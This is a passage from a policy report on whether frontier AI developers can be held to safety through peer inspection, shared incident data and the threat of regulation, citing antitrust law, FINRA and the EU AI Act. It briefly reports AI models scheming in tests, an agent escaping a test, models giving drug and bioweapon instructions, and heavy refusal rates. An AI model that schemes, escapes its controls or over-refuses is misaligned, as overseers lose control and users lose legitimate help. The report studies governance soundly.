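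The condition is partly met. Outsiders can test released models, and evaluators inside two leading developers have corrected or qualified one developer's public statements. But nobody outside can compare developers' internal conduct, and the developers control most of the evidence. The condition would be met if the leading developers published the same regular figures on internal deployment and incidents, and independent assessors could check them and name the worst performer. It would be unmet if Anthropic ended METR's access after an unwelcome finding, or if OpenAI let its pilots lapse in 2027 without giving anyone the access Altman promised.

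## Rivals checking one another

An engineer from Google DeepMind who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would notice things that a journalist or even a professional evaluator might miss. She would know from her own job which tests people skip when a launch is late and which alerts they learn to ignore. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that much of what a regulator needs to know about frontier AI is either secret or tacit (known to insiders but not written down). Competitors already have most of that tacit knowledge.

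Rivals also have a stake in what they find, since a disaster at one developer could bring new laws on all of them. They can also embarrass one another. INPO's annual meeting puts pressure on chief executives because everyone there runs the same kind of plant and recognises a bad excuse.

For peer inspection to work, the visitors need access to staff, records and unreleased models. The firms have to give each other similar access, or the more open one will soon stop. Employees have to trust that what they admit will stay private. The inspectors also need somebody to turn to when a company ignores them. INPO's warnings about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed little until the regulator shut it down.

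### Trade secrets

Nuclear operators could easily meet the first of these requirements because few of them competed for customers when INPO began. AI developers do compete, and much of their advantage lies in training methods that a visitor from a rival could remember and use. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing power for training and learns from a visit how to get the same result with 10 percent less, it would save $1 billion a year.

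Mutual inspection also benefits the leading developer least, because a follower that swaps visits with the leader learns more from the exchange than the leader does. Yet the leader's models are usually the first to reach a dangerous capability.

The risk of exposing secrets is a weaker objection to developers inspecting one another than it seems, because researchers already move often between these companies and California doesn't enforce contracts that forbid them to join a competitor. Inspections could still expose more, since a departing researcher knows mainly her own project and an inspection team would ask about all of them.

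Some information would help other developers' safety without helping their products:

| Information | Use for safety | Commercial value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | The same trick often works on other models | Low |
| Accounts and network addresses that attackers use | The same people attack several companies | Low |
| How an agent escaped from a test | Others can close the same gap | Usually low |
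| Share of internal AI work that monitors cover | Reveals whether oversight is real | Low, but embarrassing |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Gives early warning of a danger | High, because it reveals launch plans |
| How much AI speeds up the company's research | Gives early warning of runaway progress | High |
| Training methods that make a model follow instructions | Could make every model safer | High, because they also improve the product |

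Developers can most easily share information that protects them against outside attackers. Information that would show whether a company is careless is harder to share because it is either valuable or embarrassing.

### The 2025 cross-tests

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Claude entirely through Anthropic's public API, which revealed no training methods.

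OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best of the models tested at obeying a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

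Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, according to a summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The other three OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that this help included detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons.

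The exercise also revealed grading errors. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude seemed weaker than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A company that grades only its own models is less likely to catch such errors.

The results don't support a ranking, as OpenAI warned. Its staff had written some of the attacks against its own models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody probed. Tests of public models also can't detect a failure like the Hugging Face break-in.

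Neither company lost anything because of a bad result. OpenAI treated Anthropic's praise of o3 as "external validation" and said that its newer model, GPT-5, had already improved on several of the faults. It wrote that labs should "continue to hold each other accountable", but the two companies don't seem to have published a second round of tests. Techzine reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use.

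Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have kept to public models for fear of antitrust regulators. But rivals protecting their next products would have made the same choice, and no public evidence distinguishes the two explanations.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum's six members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for instance to improve their own tests.

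In February 2026 the Forum said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures, and the agreement's full text isn't public, according to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that takes other firms' jailbreaks and contributes none would face any consequences.

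The Forum warns that sharing information soon loses its value if members fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. That is a good reason to keep the channel friendly, but doing so makes it a poor way to discover that a member is neglecting its monitors. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers don't belong to the Forum.

Members have been cautious about cooperating even where their interests coincide. All of them lose when a foreign company distils their models by training its own on their answers. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He blamed antitrust law, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

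The harshest peer check of 2026 took place outside any industry scheme, when Amazon sent the White House a report about Anthropic's Fable model. The government then restricted exports of the model for 18 days. The episode shows that a competitor can find a flaw and get the government to act on it, but it also gives every developer a reason not to let competitors examine its models.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the company's September talks with Anthropic and Google to airlines helping one another with safety, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). But the standards authority the three companies are planning would reportedly leave inspection to outside auditors, and nobody has announced a plan for engineers at one company to inspect another.

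### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause would limit output.

Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs the effects. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

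The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells its rivals, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the law to this scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but the companies have little reason to expect each other to stop. A binding contract could be illegal whatever its purpose. In an intermediate version, each company signs separately with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another company's product.

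Notification, verification and penalties make a pause hold, but they are also the best evidence in court that the companies had an agreement. A pact survives more easily when rivals notice cheating quickly, and a plaintiff would ask for the records that let them notice it.

Companies have been sued for jointly penalizing rivals. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to sue the American Gas Association for refusing its gas burner a seal of approval, and utilities for refusing to supply gas to unapproved burners. In the 1980s steel companies packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of the association's code, and a competitor sued successfully. A standards authority that refused to certify a rival's model, and then persuaded cloud companies to cut off the rival's computing power, would invite similar claims.

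Public talk of a slowdown has already led to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk. They may struggle to prove an agreement, or any harm from one, since all four companies have kept competing hard. But they are asking for triple damages, so other companies' lawyers will take the case seriously.

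Congress has considered several forms of antitrust protection. Earlier in 2026 senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). On July 23 members of both parties introduced a separate bill to protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or jointly delay a model because of them. According to Just Security, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could still ask a court to stop them.

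The bill is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators had said in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to such sharing, but companies remained nervous because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. The 2015 law is itself insecure, because political objections have held up its long-term renewal, as ArcaMax reported in June.

Just Security's account comes from people who helped develop the bill, and other specialists are less enthusiastic. Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)). One pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an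 exemption a ruse.

Antitrust law is a well-founded worry for joint pauses and penalties, but a much weaker excuse for companies not to inspect one another. Checking whether a rival's monitors work doesn't limit anyone's output, and it should raise little antitrust concern as long as the engineer doesn't pass the rival's prices or launch dates to her own company. If Congress passed the bill, the companies could pause together with less legal risk, but they would still have trade secrets to protect from one another.

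### Ways around the secrecy

A neutral inspector could see everything inside each company and tell its rivals only the grade. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, though on different terms and without grading either. To preserve peer pressure, an inspector could show every company's grade to all the chief executives, as INPO does. The inspector's staff would need recent experience of frontier work. INPO keeps its own expertise current by borrowing people from its members, and an AI inspectorate could do the same if borrowed staff had to wait before returning to building models. The leading developers are often only a few months apart, so most of what an inspector had learned would be out of date after six months.

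Sharing incidents alone takes less effort and would give away few secrets. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 percent chance per year of suffering a particular kind of escape. On average, there would be one such escape a year among them. If the first company to suffer one told the others at once and they all fixed the weakness, the average would fall to 0.67. That is a real gain, but it doesn't prevent the first escape, which could be the serious one. It also depends on companies noticing their own incidents and admitting them.

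A third approach is for a rival to write a test that the owner runs on its own computers, returning only the score. The owner could then train its model on the questions, and the rival couldn't be sure which model had taken the test. A neutral body that held the questions would solve the first problem. For the second, the owner could give that body a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, which the body could check against the model the owner later deploys. This would work well for measuring dangerous abilities, but checking whether anyone monitored the model during training would require a visit.

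### When reviewers go easy on each other

American accounting firms reviewed one another's work from the late 1970s, and the largest firms never gave each other a failing review. In January 2002, weeks after the energy company Enron collapsed, Deloitte published a review approving the quality controls of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. That July, Congress gave a new independent board the job of inspecting public companies' auditors. The reviews had some value, since Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in 2005 that accounting firms gained clients after good reviews and lost them after critical ones. But the system was weakest among the largest firms, the part of the industry that frontier AI resembles. When a few firms know they will review each other again, they can return one lenient report with another.

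Rivals can also be too harsh, exaggerating a competitor's faults to win its customers. Whether they are too harsh or too lenient probably depends on who reads the results. OpenAI and Anthropic published their reviews of each other's models, and each reported unflattering findings about the other's models and its own. When reviews stay private, rivals have no commercial reason to be harsh but still share an interest in avoiding a scandal.

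INPO keeps its reviews private, yet it still gave the Peach Bottom nuclear plant its lowest grade. Its inspectors belong to a permanent organisation, so a plant can't return a favour to a particular reviewer, and the utilities' own insurer would have to pay for an accident at a dangerous plant that had been graded too generously. Nobody in AI stands to lose money in that way from a lenient review. Developers could still prevent two firms from trading favourable reports by drawing each review team at random from several companies and including an outsider.

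Many critics wouldn't trust even that. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told senators that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI (2026)). They want the government to set the standards and make independent audits compulsory. The accounting case supports their call for audits, but it doesn't show that peer review is useless alongside an independent inspector, and the nuclear industry has both.

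Frontier AI developers do not meet this condition. They have tested each other's public models once and they exchange warnings about attackers, but none inspects another's internal work or can penalise a rival for what it finds. They would partly meet the condition if the planned standards authority sent mixed teams into Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and showed all three chief executives the results. They would fully meet it if Meta and SpaceXAI also joined and a bad report had consequences for a company, such as losing its insurance or its place on a cloud service, under rules that the antitrust authorities had approved.

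## A credible threat of regulation

Developers that won't inspect one another may still restrain themselves if they expect the government to impose stricter rules otherwise. This motive, called regulatory preemption, can work even when rivals don't trust each other, as long as officials have the power to impose those rules and companies believe they would.

### Restraint that heads off a law

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published the best-known model of preemption in 2000, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In the model, firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. The people they harm then decide whether to organise politically, which takes money and effort. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. The more firms restrain themselves, the less a law can add, and if the remaining gain isn't worth the money and effort of organising, nobody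 campaigns.

Suppose each percentage point that an industry cuts from its pollution is worth $10 million to the public. A law would require a 30 percent cut, and campaigning for it would cost $100 million. If firms do nothing, the law is worth $300 million and people campaign. If firms voluntarily cut pollution by 20 percent, a law would add only $100 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so people don't campaign. The firms avoid the last 10 points, and the public gains $200 million, the same as it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. This is why the three economists could show that, under some conditions, preemption leaves nobody worse off than a law would.

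That campaign was certain to succeed. If its chance of success is instead p, the smallest cut that prevents it is 30 − 10/p percent. Firms need to cut only 10 percent when p is one half, and nothing when p is one third or less, even though the public would still gain $300 million from a law. The cut firms make therefore depends on how likely a law is as well as on how much good it would do.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in American states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since people who have already organised can campaign more easily, and found that firms reduced their releases more where membership was higher. States with many conservationists may also have had stricter inspectors or more demanding customers, so preemption may not explain the whole difference.

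A threat can also produce promises that firms don't keep. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American plants that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had promised to regulate themselves. The plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor records were the least likely to improve.

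Online advertising shows what can happen when a threat fades. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a privacy law, and advertising companies drew up a joint code through a body called the Network Advertising Initiative. The agency dropped its request the next year. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon recount in *Many Failures* (2011) that the body soon shrank to two members and grew again after the FTC returned to the subject.

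The model assumes that firms can't reverse their restraint once the campaign ends. That is roughly true of a factory that has installed new equipment, but an AI developer can quickly edit its safety framework. Anthropic cited the US government's declining interest in safety rules as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause. A developer's promise is therefore worth less to the public than the same restraint written into law.

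### A possible law and an existing regulator

A new law would apply to the whole industry, so a developer whose carelessness provokes one would bear only part of the burden, as with damage to a shared reputation.

When a regulator can penalise one firm, the careless firm bears the whole penalty. The nuclear regulator, for example, can close a single plant while rival plants keep running. The threat of a law can persuade firms to write rules, but an existing regulator is therefore better at making each firm follow them.

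American finance has used this arrangement since 1934. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises the industry's self-regulatory organisations. The main one for brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Thomas explains that a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep trading. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget.

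FINRA drafts its own rules. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes go out for public comment first and need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members, and it can fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them for life. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and restitution. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

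A purely private AI body would lack most of these powers:

| | FINRA under the SEC | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Developers can stay out or resign |
| Rules | Binding, with SEC approval or review | Binding only while members agree |
| Access to records | Members must provide them | Depends on consent or contract |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, a permanent bar | Expulsion, or penalties that members agreed to in a contract |
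| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Whatever the members set up |
| Antitrust | Federal law provides for joint rules | Competitors and customers can sue |

A private body also could not test for every danger. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, sets a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, as tests of a frontier model soon would. The piece, by three experts including two former government AI officials, also compares companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes using only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe, while letting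 companies pay for shared testing equipment.

Government supervision doesn't prevent every failure. FINRA and its predecessor, the dealers' own association, failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose firm was a member for decades. In 1994 two economists noticed a problem that neither the association had stopped nor the government had found. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5. Once this was exposed, the SEC made the association put more outsiders on its board, as Thomas recounts, but no agency could force such a change on a private AI body.

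The threat of expulsion might be less credible in AI. FINRA can bar one of 3,000 firms and customers will barely notice. Barring OpenAI or Anthropic would cut off millions of people and many government offices, so a regulator would hesitate. Short suspensions of a single model, or fines proportional to revenue, would be easier to carry out.

A government can also offer a reward for joining. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is valuable only if developers fear such lawsuits, so the plan relies on the threat of existing liability rather than the threat of a new law.

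### Washington's improvised summer

In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of several AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft, under which a developer could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to qualify, and could then give officials and "trusted partners" access to it for up to 90 days before release. The draft ruled out any compulsory licence.

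David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly told him the industry worried that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice and let China catch up. According to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump before the cancellation. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, had asked for compulsory testing.

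Sacks's worry is some evidence that the industry took the threat seriously. But the episode also shows a weakness in applying the preemption model to this White House. Under that model, firms have a reason to restrain themselves when restraint is the easiest way to avoid a law, and calling the president is far easier than holding back an AI model for 90 days.

Trump signed a weaker order on June 2. It cut the voluntary review to 30 days, Clark reports in *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight*. An analyst writing for Just Security thought the order's plan for a government benchmark was a good basis for a future compulsory system, but that the administration had weakened that basis by refusing to make reviews binding. By contrast, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Newsday that letting the NSA's director decide which models qualify was a "dangerous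 precedent", because the government could use the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a general launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence without a law behind it. The Center, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president could secretly favour one company over another.

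In August the administration agreed on a review framework with the leading developers, including Meta, and then declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

These interventions show that the US government can stop a frontier model within days, which should make the threat of regulation very credible. But the threat encourages care only if careful companies are less likely to be restricted, and it isn't clear that they are. Suppose a restriction costs a developer $1 billion. If a careless developer has a 30 percent chance of being restricted and a careful one has a 5 percent chance, being careful saves an expected $250 million. If the careful developer's chance is instead 25 percent, being careful saves only $50 million, even though the government intervenes more often.

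The government imposed the export control in response to a reported flaw in Fable's safeguards, so it wasn't arbitrary. But the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for a form of restraint, refusing some military uses of its models. A developer watching both events might conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than good safeguards. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that scrapping the May order would leave the government to deal with models case by case, without stable rules, as the Commerce Department did within three weeks.

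### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The Joint Commitment is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump signed it too.

Each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and that the staff in charge must have enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Some companies were already doing some of this.

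The terms describe procedures, like the certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005. A company that hired an auditor, received a bad report and passed it to its board would have done everything it promised. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

He also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse the models. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, the agency that usually sues companies for breaking their public promises. The FTC could in principle treat a false claim to have followed the accord as consumer deception, so the accord might have some legal force under a different administration.

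On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In the preemption model, firms volunteer restraint because the government might otherwise act. These companies volunteered at an event where the government came close to promising not to regulate them. They may have been responding to other pressure, such as the lawsuits, the public anger after the Hugging Face break-in, or the export controls in June.

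### Congress and the states

Congress has not filled the gap, although Thomas cites a poll in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if that slowed progress. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

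Some of the companies want a law. According to Axios, Amodei has called for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block model releases from the start. Demis Hassabis prefers a body like FINRA that starts with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. Their support makes sense if a law would also bind their rivals, though it doesn't fit a model in which firms dread regulation. The threat of regulation would then work mainly on companies like Meta that oppose such a law.

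Asking for a law also lets a company influence what is in it. The Next Web reported that on October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That power would be much harder to use than the one Amodei had described in public. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main proposal already before Congress.

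Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that wording. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. So California can partly enforce a promise that began as self-regulation. But Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, and a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

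Members of Congress and the president have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House proposal that a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state laws but, in exchange, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

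Overriding state laws could strengthen or weaken the threat to developers, depending on what replaces them. The Senate draft would replace small fines with a power that every developer would have to take seriously. An override that put little in their place would remove the only American laws written specifically to hold developers to their safety frameworks.

### The European Union

The European Union has the strongest regulatory powers already in force. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its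 worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU also has a regulator backing a voluntary code. Outside experts drafted the code of practice in 2025 with advice from the companies, and a developer that follows it can use it to show that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it obeys the law. Developers cannot escape their legal duties by staying out of the code, a safeguard that Responsible Care lacked.

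The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it mostly doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. European governments have also shown that they will make concessions. Brookings notes that the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, although other transparency rules took effect on August 2 as planned. In September 2026 the EU and 21 countries issued a joint statement on AI, but a statement alone doesn't give officials the power to fine developers.

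| Authority | What it can do to a careless developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Restrict exports of a model, stop buying from the company | No published standard for developers to meet |
| California | Seek up to $1 million per violation | Small beside developers' revenue |
| New York, from January 2027 | Seek up to $3 million for repeat violations | Small beside developers' revenue |
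| European Union | Fine 3 percent of revenue, restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly misses internal deployment |

### A first step or a way to avoid a law

Supporters of the Joint Commitment see it as a flexible start while the science is young. The signed text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026), who had criticised the June order, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. Safety frameworks are a good precedent for turning voluntary steps into law. They began as voluntary documents, and by 2026 California required large developers to have one. Legislators could copy an existing practice, which the companies could hardly call unworkable.

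Critics think such commitments reduce the pressure for regulation. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology research centre at Harvard, said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. The privacy code's collapse supports the critics' view, and so does the coal industry's voluntary plan for ash, which officials accepted in place of rules before the 2008 spill in Tennessee. In the preemption model, companies volunteer solely to reduce the pressure for regulation. That isn't necessarily bad for the public if their restraint is real and lasts.

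The companies' lobbying would be better evidence of which side is right than Congress's failure to pass a law in the next year or two, because Congress was deadlocked before anyone signed the accord. If the accord is a first step, its signatories would be expected to support bills that make the same audits compulsory, including bills that go against their commercial interests. If it is a substitute for law, they would be expected to cite it as a reason to wait. Another useful sign would be whether the companies keep paying for serious audits after policymakers in Washington lose interest, since that is when the privacy code collapsed.

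Europe offers another test, because the same companies face a regulator there and have made only promises at home. If developers gave the Commission evidence that they refused to give American auditors, or strengthened their safeguards only after the Commission asked, that would suggest that the legal threat, not the accord, was influencing their behavior. If they were equally careful where no law required it, the critics would have less reason to worry.

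The condition is partly met. European officials can punish a careless developer severely, and California can hold one to its own framework, but US federal officials intervene without published rules and the president opposes a law. No US regulator enforces the industry's joint promises. The condition would be met if Congress gave an agency the power to delay a model that failed a published test, or if the European Commission forced a leading developer to change or withdraw a model. It would be missing if Congress overrode state laws without creating comparable duties and the Commission took no action after a serious breach.
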